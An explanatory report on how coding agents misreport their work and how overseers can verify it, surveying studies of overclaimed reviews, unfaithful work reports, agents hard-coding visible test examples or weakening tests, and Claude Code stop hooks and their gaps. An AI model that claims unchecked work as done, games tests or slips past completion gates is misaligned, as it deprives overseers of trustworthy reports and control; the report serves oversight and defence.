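An agent can also open a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form, as if the file had contained that version. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The transcript would show that the agent opened the file, so an overseer can catch this error only by comparing the report's description with the file.

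### What subagents change

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models with subagents either required or forbidden, in 600 runs each. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195.

But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models; the GPT models were already close to 100%.

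There were still fewer misleading reports overall when subagents were required. Multiplying the misleading shares by the numbers of incomplete reviews gives 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them. The higher misleading share with subagents does not establish that delegation makes an agent less honest, because the reviews that stay incomplete despite the extra help may differ from the rest. An agent that split up the reading may also find it harder to notice that a subagent never returned its part.

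All these rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The 80.4% figure is therefore a reason for caution about long, tedious reviews, but a poor estimate for a small bug fix. The judge gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

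### Reports from everyday work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from a developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong.

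The 22.58% figure is a share of complaints, not the share of sessions in which agents misreport their work. A session can contain several episodes or none. Even if each of the roughly 3,640 self-reporting episodes came from a different session, they would involve less than 18% of all sessions. But a false report leaves no episode if the developer never notices it or fixes the problem without complaining. The true rate per session could therefore be lower or higher than 22.58%.

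Between February 2025 and April 2026, self-reporting problems grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell. The growth in share was not statistically significant within command-line sessions alone or code-editor sessions alone. Self-reporting problems make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period, so the shift toward command-line tools may explain part of the growth.

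The judge in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false report, or involved blatant conduct, such as inventing test results.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also used SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, but with a much lower threshold. They sampled at most one report per session and compared its claims with the preceding transcript. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that contradicted the transcript or went beyond what it established. Sixty-two of these reports contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

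Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They chose one report per session, so each report in a long session was less likely to be selected. The figure may also be too low, because they couldn't resolve some claims and may not have extracted others. They also didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test, so they might not have counted the invoice agent's claim about the permissions requirement if the code appeared to enforce it. An overseer deciding whether to accept the work should be stricter and treat that requirement as untested.

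### Kinds of unfaithful claims

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories and eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work, unhandled conditions, intermediate results presented as proof | A plugin passed a test with a mock client, the agent promised a normal startup, and the program hung |
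| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities, actions or check results | The agent kept only a line saying that a tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes, incorrect rules | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it from the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source, object or version | The agent called its new fix healthy in production, but the health result belonged to an older version |

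The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They also reflect what users notice. A wrong explanation is harder to notice than a feature that fails to start, and it can go unchallenged for months.

Many of these reports included real achievements. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the user's proposed change tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so the work never reached the branch where the user needed it. The tests checked only the code and didn't show whether the push had gone to the right place. Users had to send a median of three more messages to resolve a disputed claim.

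### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra and the four categories to extract claims from a report and compare them with the transcript. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
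|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1, an overall score for both faithful and unfaithful claims | 93.06% | 80.42% |

These rates correspond to 484 unfaithful claims, or about one in five. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple prompt caught 289 and raised 78. An overseer who has time only for a simple prompt can expect it to miss about four in ten unfaithful claims.

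In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this discrepancy, which the simple request missed. But FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file. The researchers accepted that claim because the file had not existed before, the command normally creates it, and the installation had succeeded. A checker that requires separate confirmation of every ordinary side effect will waste the overseer's time.

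The comparison does not show how much the four categories help on their own, because FaithDetector's instructions also impose a fixed procedure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels, which served as the correct answers, may share some of the detector's errors. FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, so it is safer to use it for finding suspicious claims than for clearing a report. The overseer should still check the evidence for any claim on which the decision to go live depends.

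### Developers' own tests of honest summaries

Developers also test how honestly their models report on their work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes giving the model the transcript of a coding session that had not fully succeeded. Some tests might be failing, a requested feature might be missing, or the agent might have made a design decision without approval. The user then asks for a summary of the work, sometimes praising it, but never asks whether anything went wrong.

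Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Fable 5's system card. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. That finding comes from a broader automated audit, and Mythos 5.1's system card lists no separate test of code summaries, so there is no comparable percentage.

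OverclaimBench also tested Fable 5, and the model's reports were misleading in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs (about 75%). The same model scored under 5% on the other test, so most of the gap must come from how the tests were designed.

The biggest difference is probably the kind of problem. Anthropic's transcripts contain visible evidence of the problem, such as a failing test in the output. In OverclaimBench, the problem is a file the agent never opened, which produces no error message. To report it, the agent has to compare the files it opened with the files it was supposed to open.

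In Anthropic's test, the model summarizes a supplied transcript of actions it did not take, while agents in OverclaimBench report on their own reviews. A model may be more candid about mistakes that aren't its own, although neither test isolates this effect. Anthropic also asks for the summary in a separate message, partly to stop the model from returning to the task. An agent in OverclaimBench decides when its review is finished and has to include the review's scope in the result.

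Anthropic's transcripts are also shorter than many of the real sessions in which the problem occurs. The company still considers the improvement in Opus 4.8 genuine, and a drop from 27.6% to 3.7% on the same test is good evidence of that. The low rate gives an overseer reason to expect that Opus 4.8 will usually mention a failing test it has seen, but not reason to believe its report that it read every file.

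## Setting the required checks before work begins

Comparing a work report with its transcript reveals skipped checks only after the agent has finished. An overseer who writes the required checks beforehand knows which results to expect and can obtain them without relying on the report. This takes time at the start and removes some of the agent's freedom, and that freedom has real advantages.

### The case for letting the agent choose

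An agent that has just edited the code knows what it changed and why. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that tests written by a model with the bug report and the proposed fix caught real Python bugs far more reliably than general-purpose tests did. The comparison is uneven, because whoever wrote the general-purpose tests didn't know about the bugs. But a coding agent at the end of a session has the same advantage over an overseer who listed the required checks in advance.

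The second argument is about time. Suppose the billing program's 1,170 existing tests take 20 minutes to run, and the agent edits the code 15 times. Running all of them after each edit would take five hours, most of it spent on tests that the edits could not affect.

New work also needs new checks. The spreadsheet export has no tests before the agent starts, so a rule to run the existing tests would leave the first seven requirements unchecked. The agent may also find cases in the data that the overseer didn't know about, such as the customer names with line breaks.

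### The case for the overseer

An agent's understanding of the code includes its mistakes about the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often a model's tests accept a fault as correct behavior. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. They then gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and had it write tests for the changed lines.

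Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed the fault by doing the opposite. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

A test that enforces a fault does more harm than a missing test, because it fails when a developer repairs the fault, and the developer then has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests as the projects changed, and 83 to 91% still enforced their faults after several changes. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14 to 30% of the faults.

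The experiment's conditions were less favorable to the model than those of ordinary work. The model had no separate statement of what the code should do, whereas a coding agent has the user's request as another source of expected results. The model also had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, and the planted faults were artificial. The experiment therefore shows what happens when tests take their expected results from the code, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents do this when they have a good specification.

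Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests stop being independent evidence when AI writes them as well as the code. The user then has to check whether the tests capture the intent, which replaces one reviewing job with another. They also object to demanding tests for every piece of work. A script that someone will run once to rename photographs hardly needs a list of required checks. But if the work will stay in use, the overseer can write down a requirement once and avoid verifying it by hand after every change.

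A good list of required checks draws on both the agent and the overseer, because the agent usually knows better where the code might break and the overseer usually knows better what result would be correct.

### Writing the list

The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn each requirement into at least one check, with an expected result taken from the request.
2. Name the exact command and the conditions under which it must run.
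3. Protect the test files.
4. Decide which checks to keep hidden from the agent.
5. Let the agent add checks but not drop any.

Writing the checks first often improves the request. To write a check for "users can export only their own invoices", the overseer has to decide whether a colleague's invoices at the same company count as the user's own. Deciding this beforehand keeps the agent from building the same misreading into both its code and its tests. An agent or another model can draft the checks, but the overseer should confirm the expected results before any code is written, so that they can't be copied from what the code does.

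Willison's rule that a test should fail without the change is easy to neglect when the requirement is speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only one in nine of agents' fixes for performance problems included a performance test. Among fixes that developers had accepted, the accompanying tests passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases. For the invoices, a check of the one-minute limit will fail at first because there is no export yet, so that failure doesn't show that the check can detect a slow export. The overseer can test this by running the check against a dummy export that waits 61 seconds.

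For the second step, "run the tests" is too vague, as Holloran's `lint` and `lint:ci` commands showed. Suppose the new required tests are in `tests/required`. The agent can run `pytest tests/required` while it works, but the final check is `pytest`, which here runs every test in the project. The final run uses a fresh copy of the submitted code and the same versions of Python and the database as the live system. It passes only if every required test ran and passed. The overseer should compare the tests' names with the list instead of counting them, because if a required test were deleted, a test the agent had added could keep the count the same.

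Protecting the test files stops the agent from weakening a check to make its code pass, as Kimi K3 did when it replaced a correct expected value. The simplest method is to copy the overseer's version of the tests over the agent's before the final run. The same protection should cover the settings that determine which tests run, since an agent can disable a test without editing the test file.

An agent may drop a good test without trying to hide anything. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) had models update a program's tests after its code changed. When the change altered the program's behavior, the models wrote an average of 9.7 new tests and discarded 8.8 that were still valid. When the change preserved the behavior, they discarded 10.9, and the resulting tests covered less of the code. If a change in requirements does make an old test wrong, the agent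 should propose removing it and explain why, and the overseer should decide.

Here is the resulting list for the invoice export:

| Requirement | Check the agent can see | Case kept hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Column order | The heading line matches the list in the request exactly | None |
| 2. Date format | Invoices from April 3 and December 31 show the dates in the required format | An invoice from February 29 |
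| 3. Two decimals | Amounts of 5, 5.1 and 1,234.5 end in .00, .10 and .50 | A refund of 0.5 |
| 4. Names with commas | A separate program reads the file and recovers "Smith, Jones" as one name | A name with a comma and quotation marks |
| 5. Own invoices only | Two users at one company export the same month, and each file holds exactly that user's invoice numbers | One user asks directly for the other's invoice |
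| 6. Empty date range | A month without invoices gives one line, the headings | A range that ends the day before the first invoice |
| 7. 100,000 invoices in a minute | Three exports on the CI machine each take under 60 seconds and contain 100,000 invoices | The same size with different customers and dates |
| 8. PDF export unchanged | All 1,170 existing tests pass | The text of 20 stored PDFs matches new exports of the same invoices |

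The dates in the second row were chosen to catch an export that swaps the day and month. That error turns April 3 into March 4, but a test with April 4 would miss it because the swap leaves the date unchanged. The fourth row uses a separate program because an agent's own reading code could share a mistake with its writing code and cancel it out.

Every hidden case tests something that the request already requires. The list doesn't include a test for names with line breaks but no commas, so the agent would add that test itself. Having a list doesn't ensure that the agent runs the tests, so the overseer needs some way to enforce it.

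### Running fewer of the existing tests

The check in the last row takes the longest, since it requires 20 minutes of tests for a change that may affect only a few of them. Software engineers have long studied how to choose which of a program's tests to rerun after a change, a problem called regression test selection.

*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) defines when such a selection is safe. A test matters if the old and new programs give different outputs on it. A method's inclusiveness is the percentage of these tests that it selects. If 8 of a program's 50 tests matter and a method selects 2 of the 8, its inclusiveness is 25%. A method is safe if its inclusiveness is 100% for every program, every change and every set of tests.

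No method can always identify in advance exactly which tests matter. A safe method therefore selects a larger group that is sure to include them: the tests that run new or changed code, and those that used to run now-deleted code.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, which Rothermel and Harrold published the following year, gives an algorithm for finding these tests. The algorithm uses a record of the path each test took through the old program. It represents the old and new programs as diagrams of their possible paths and follows both diagrams in parallel. Where it reaches a difference, it selects every test whose recorded path led there.

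Their example program averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file that causes an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer changes only the line that reports the error, the algorithm selects only the second test, because the other two never reached that line.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The old program finished and gave the correct output on every test.
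- Someone can identify the tests that no longer apply to the new program.
- Nothing except the code has changed that could affect the output.

Agents' work can violate all three assumptions. If an earlier session left a test that enforces a fault, the old program's output on that test was already wrong. An agent may also misjudge which tests no longer apply. The third assumption failed for Holloran, whose two versions of Node made his tests fail in CI even though the code was the same.

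Even when the assumptions hold, a safe selection can't reveal faults that the full test suite would miss. Rothermel and Harrold treat the question of where a program needs new tests as a separate problem.

An agent that picks the tests that look relevant does so without the path records or the analysis. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that most systems for repairing software with language models rely on the model's judgment to select tests. One of them, Agentless, records which tests pass before the repair, prompts the model to choose the ones related to the edited code, and rejects any repair that breaks a chosen test. It can accept a harmful repair if the model omits a relevant test, or reject a good repair if the model includes an irrelevant one. The survey also warns that the available selection tools for Python are not safe, so installing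 one may not solve the problem.

Giving the agent better information might help. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that maps each source file to the tests that depend on it, including indirect dependencies that an agent would miss by running only the nearest tests. In a trial with a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's changes broke 6.08% of the previously passing tests without the map and 1.82% with it. Telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised the figure to 9.94%.

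A handful of tasks account for most of these differences. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe damage, and setting them aside changes the comparison:

| Setup | Tests broken in all 100 tasks | Tests broken outside the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 562 | 156 |
| Instruction to write tests first | 799 | 112 |
| The same instruction plus the map | 155 | 143 |

In four of the five tasks, the agent with the map submitted no change, so it couldn't break anything. The share of submitted changes that broke at least one test was 30.2% without help and 33.3% with the map. The map may have helped prevent a few disasters, but the experiment is weak evidence that naming the relevant tests makes ordinary changes safer, or that telling an agent to write tests first does harm.

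For the invoices, it is reasonable to let the agent choose which existing tests to run while it works, and to require all 1,170 on the final version. The agent gets quick feedback, and a poor choice slows it down but doesn't reduce the number of tests run on the final version.

### What auditors do when a client limits the scope

Financial auditing has formal rules for a similar problem. A company prepares its own accounts, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion. The company has an interest in what the auditor examines, so auditing standards specify what happens if the company tries to restrict the audit.

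*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish accounting regulator IAASA, covers restrictions on an audit that the auditor discovers after accepting the job. If the restriction is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the people who oversee management and look for another way to get the evidence.

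If there is no other way, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when any undetected errors could be material but not pervasive. This opinion approves the accounts except for the affected part. When the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw or, if that isn't possible, disclaim an opinion (decline to give one).

The American rule is stricter about the client's role. Under *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees public company audits, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. The standard also makes the auditor, not the client, responsible for describing the audit's scope. If the auditor gives a qualified opinion, its exception must be for the possible effects on the accounts, because readers can't tell from the restriction alone what might be wrong.

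For the invoice export, "approved, except that we did not test permissions" is the kind of wording the PCAOB rejects. If the statement were "approved, except that users may be able to export other people's invoices," the team would know what it was risking. In a billing program, that risk is probably serious enough to withhold approval altogether. The overseer should write this statement from the check results, because an agent that describes its own scope is in the same position as the client.

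The comparison with auditors is limited because they examine a sample of the evidence under professional duties and legal liability, and an agent has neither. But the auditor's default of counting missing evidence against approval still applies, and Milgrom's skeptical buyer shares it.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence requires verifiers who did not develop the product and who form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organization chooses what to test and how. Financial independence means someone other than the developers controls the testing budget. By this standard, an agent that writes its own tests has none of the three. An overseer who derives the checks from the request, sets their scope and reserves time to run them provides some of each,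 although a small team will rarely have separate organizations.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A fixed list of checks covers only what its author thought of. A small study from August 2025 shows how much such a list can miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and ran hidden tests written by the projects' developers. The agent passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without further work.

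All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, and one still had an error in its main function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change acceptable. Both projects have unusually high standards, and four changes are far too few to establish a general rate.

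METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four developers who maintain the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even after allowing for that inconsistency, they would not have accepted about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

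Some of the reviewers' objections concerned style and the projects' conventions. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would resolve many of the objections. All five models are more than a year old, so the proportion may be different today. But whichever model is used, passing these tests doesn't show that the work is acceptable, because they never checked for documentation or readable code.

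An overseer can add some of these expectations to the list. A formatter can check style, and a simple script can check that every new function has documentation. A reviewer still has to judge whether the design will be easy to maintain. Rejected changes are a good source of further entries, since each may reveal a requirement the team had taken for granted.

Writing more tests can cause the opposite problem, where a check enforces something the request never asked for. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Some hidden tests required implementation details or enforced requirements that the agent could not have inferred. Others checked too little, so incomplete work could pass, and some task descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. Engineers reviewing the tasks found too little coverage in 9.4% of them, while a review led by AI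 agents found it in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers disagree about whether a test is adequate.

The invoice team would make this mistake if a hidden test required the file to be named `invoices.csv` but the request didn't specify a name. To prevent this, the overseer can write next to each hidden test the sentence in the request that justifies it. If no sentence justifies a test, the overseer should either change the request or remove the test.

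### When visible checks become the target

Agents can also pass a visible check without meeting the requirement behind it. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In most of the 25 tasks, the coding agent received a full written requirement and two example cases. It could submit versions, see their scores on the examples, and keep working. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the written requirement that the examples left out.

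Of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 11 finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one of them had written the two examples into its code.

That comparison doesn't show whether an agent did badly on the hidden cases because it tailored its work to the examples or because it never built the parts that the examples didn't exercise. In a second group of tasks, the coding agent had to improve an existing agent's score, and the researchers drew the visible and hidden cases from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones.

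Luck may explain part of that difference, because the benchmark kept whichever version had scored best on the visible cases. But Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of tailoring in 14 of the 25 attempts. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked for keywords in each task and followed prepared instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. This raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1.

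These tasks are unusually difficult, and the highest average for building a new agent was 19.1 out of 100. A large gap there does not imply an equally large one on an invoice export, but the same thing can happen on a small scale. If the visible test for the fourth requirement uses only "Smith, Jones", an agent could pass it by handling a single comma and still mishandle a name that contains two.

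### Dividing the checks between visible and hidden

It would be a mistake to respond by hiding everything. On two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples and ran each version three times:

| Task | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into editable slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

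The scores are averages on hidden cases. Two examples made a large difference, probably because they show details such as how to start the program and what form the output should take. Adding two more did not help, although with three attempts per cell, the drop on the slides task could be chance. In a separate comparison, the PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 with an instruction to write additional cases and run the finished agent. That difference was within the normal variation between attempts, and the slides score barely changed.

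Visible checks help the agent do the work. The overseer also needs hidden checks, because the agent can't tailor its work to pass them. A visible check can partly serve this purpose if it covers its requirement completely, as a check against the fixed list of column headings does. Hidden checks are most useful for permissions and customer names, which have too many possible cases to list.

A hidden check loses its independence once the agent learns what it contains. If the overseer shows the agent the failing case and its expected result, the agent can fix that case and leave a similar one broken. Naming only the failed requirement reveals less, but repeated attempts still make a pass weaker evidence that the work is correct, just as picking the best result from several checks does.

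Withholding all information also has a drawback, because the agent then has to guess what went wrong. The overseer can instead give the agent the failing case, move it to the visible list, and write a new hidden case for the same requirement. For the invoices, if the name with quotation marks fails, it becomes a permanent visible test, and the next hidden case might be a name with two commas.

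## Enforcing checks when the agent wants to stop

An agent that has read the invoice team's list of required checks can still stop before running them, because its session ends as soon as it writes a message without calling a tool. A completion gate is a step that runs at that moment and either asks the agent to run checks or blocks completion until they pass.

Suppose the invoice agent writes that the export is finished. Before the session can end, the program around the model runs the gate's script, which runs the required tests, and reads the script's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. If the tests pass, the session ends. If the permission test fails, the program adds the error to the conversation and queries the model again. The agent goes back to work, and the script runs again the next time it tries to stop. If the tests never finish or the test runner is missing,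 the tests have neither passed nor failed, and the program needs a rule for whether the agent may stop anyway.

Many gates are weaker than this and only send the agent a message. An instruction at the start of the task, with no gate at the end, is weaker still.

| | Instruction in the prompt | Message when the agent tries to stop | Software that runs the checks and blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checks | The agent, guided by the instruction | The agent, guided by the message | The overseer |
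| Who runs them | The agent | The agent | The software |
| Who reads the result | The agent | The agent | The software |
| What the agent can skip | Any check | Any check | Checks that aren't on the list |

Standing instructions usually go in a file such as AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. They take almost no effort to add, but agents follow them inconsistently. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites results from ANCHOR, a benchmark that gives coding agents constraints such as how to validate their work, what order to do it in and how to report it. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every constraint.

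### Seventeen ways to prompt a check

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs for checking an agent's work. It tested seven models (two versions of Qwen, two of DeepSeek, and one each of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax) on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times per design.

The designs intervened at four points: in the opening prompt, during the work, when the agent tried to stop, and through a separate model that reviewed the result. When the agent tried to stop, it received one of three messages. The first told it to re-read every change and look for mistakes. The second told it to run the changed program the way its user would, and read the real output and exit code. The third said that an automated verification had found the task incomplete and that the agent should keep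 working. No verification had taken place, and this message was sent whether or not the work was correct.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the message's role, which marks whether it comes from the operator (a system message) or the user (a user message). In the table, "automated" means a user message with a note that it did not come from the user. The "early" designs also intervened once 80% of the time limit had passed, in case the agent never tried to stop. The figures are average changes in the percentage of tasks solved, from about 55% on Terminal-Bench and 71% on SWE-bench.

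| Design | Role | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction to run the work | System | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Opening instruction to run the work | User | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Reminder every third turn | System | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| Reminder after each edit | System | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Reminder after each edit | User | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Gate: re-read the changes | Automated | +0.7 | +0.5 |
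| Gate: run it and read the output | Automated | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Gate: run it and read the output | System | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Gate: run it and read the output | User | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| Gate: run it and read the output | User, early | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Gate: "not complete" | Automated | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Gate: "not complete" | User | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Gate: "not complete" | User, early | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| Separate reviewer, four designs | – | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

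Re-reading the changes hardly helped. Each average covers roughly 600 runs, so gaps of two or three points between designs could be due to chance. No message role was consistently best, but intervening early helped in all four comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, 50% to 93% of runs reached the gate, depending on the model and the design, and many of the others had probably run out of time.

The "not complete" message worked mainly by making agents do more. Agents took a median of 12 to 19 further steps after the user version, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after the request to re-read. They changed files in 86 to 96% of the runs in which the message appeared. This extra work raised the cost to between 1.60 and 1.76 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench, and to about 1.5 times on SWE-bench. The early request to run the program raised it to 1.13 and 1.20 times the baseline. Opening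 instructions and reminders cost at most 12% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench, and less than the baseline on SWE-bench.

Averages also hide large differences between models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.8-Max gained 4 to 13.3 points from each of the eight gates. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 1.2 points from only one gate and lost points with six. On SWE-bench, the same gates changed Qwen3.8-Max's score by between −6.9 and +4.6 points, so a team can't assume that a gate that helps on one kind of work will help on another.

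Two cases show that a gate can help or hurt. MiniMax-M2.5 had written a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. After an early "not complete" message, it found that the pattern missed dates before the address and fixed the pattern. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes several branches of a project. When the gate prompted it to run its work, it tested the server by committing sample content to the published branches and left it there, so its submission failed.

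The separate reviewer was a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which could run its own checks but wasn't allowed to change the work. It gave the best average gain on both benchmarks. The total cost, including the agent's repairs, was 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 1.04 times on SWE-bench. Using four reviewers instead of one added another 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench. In one run, the reviewer correctly reported that some cleanup code didn't finish after a cancellation, but the report came too late, and the agent hit its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

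Zhang and colleagues also used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, and had people compare the results without knowing which design produced each one. Raters preferred the baseline by 3.2 points over both the opening instructions and the reminders. They preferred the early gate to the baseline by 2.7 points, and the reviewed work to the baseline by 13.2 to 23.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that teams should not ask an agent to recheck its own work at the end, because the gains are small for the money. That conclusion is fair for the gates they tested, although the best of these nearly matched the reviewer on SWE-bench. They also chose the tasks partly to leave room for improvement, so gains on ordinary work may be smaller. More importantly, every gate in the table sent one message and then accepted the agent's next attempt to stop, whatever the agent had done in between.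 The experiment therefore provides little evidence about software that runs the required tests itself and blocks completion until they pass.

### Stop hooks and goals in Claude Code

Claude Code offers that stronger kind of gate as a stop hook, usually a script that runs every time Claude finishes responding. It also runs when Claude has only paused to ask a question. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* specifies what follows from each outcome, assuming the script doesn't also print a decision in a structured format:

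| Outcome of the script | Result |
|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | Claude may stop |
| Exit code 2 | Claude receives the error text and continues |
| Exit code 1, or any other | Claude may stop |
| The script reaches its time limit | Claude may stop |
| The script is missing or won't start | Claude may stop |
| Eight blocks in a row without a tool call | Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn |

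The third row is easy to get wrong because exit code 1 is the conventional signal for failure, and `pytest` returns it when a test fails. If the invoice team registers plain `pytest` as its stop hook, the tests will run every time the agent tries to stop, but failing tests won't block it. The hook script has to return exit code 2 when a test fails.

The hook can also time out. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script has 10 minutes to run by default, but the billing program's existing tests take 20, so Claude Code would cancel the run halfway and let Claude stop. The team could raise the limit, but it would probably be better to run only the new required tests in the hook and leave the full suite to CI.

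For some other events, a team can set Claude Code to block the action when a hook fails to run, but that setting has no effect on stop hooks. Anthropic's reason is that blocking a stop sends Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. This prevents a pointless loop, but it also means a session can end without the checks having passed, so the overseer has to look for the test output.

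To avoid loops, Anthropic's guide recommends that a stop hook exit early when `stop_hook_active` is true, which means Claude is already continuing because of an earlier block. A script that follows this advice blocks Claude once and then lets it stop even if the tests still fail, much like the single messages in the experiment. To keep blocking, the script has to run the tests again each time and keep its own count of attempts. The built-in cap of eight won't stop an agent that keeps editing, because each tool call resets the cap's count.

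A team must also protect the hook, because Claude Code normally picks up edits to hooks in the project's settings automatically, including edits that weaken them. Administrators can put hooks in managed settings, which users and projects can't switch off. The hook's script and the tests it calls need the same protection.

The `/goal` command is easier to set up. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean", and after each turn a small, fast model judges whether it is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that this model judges only from the conversation and does not run commands or read files.

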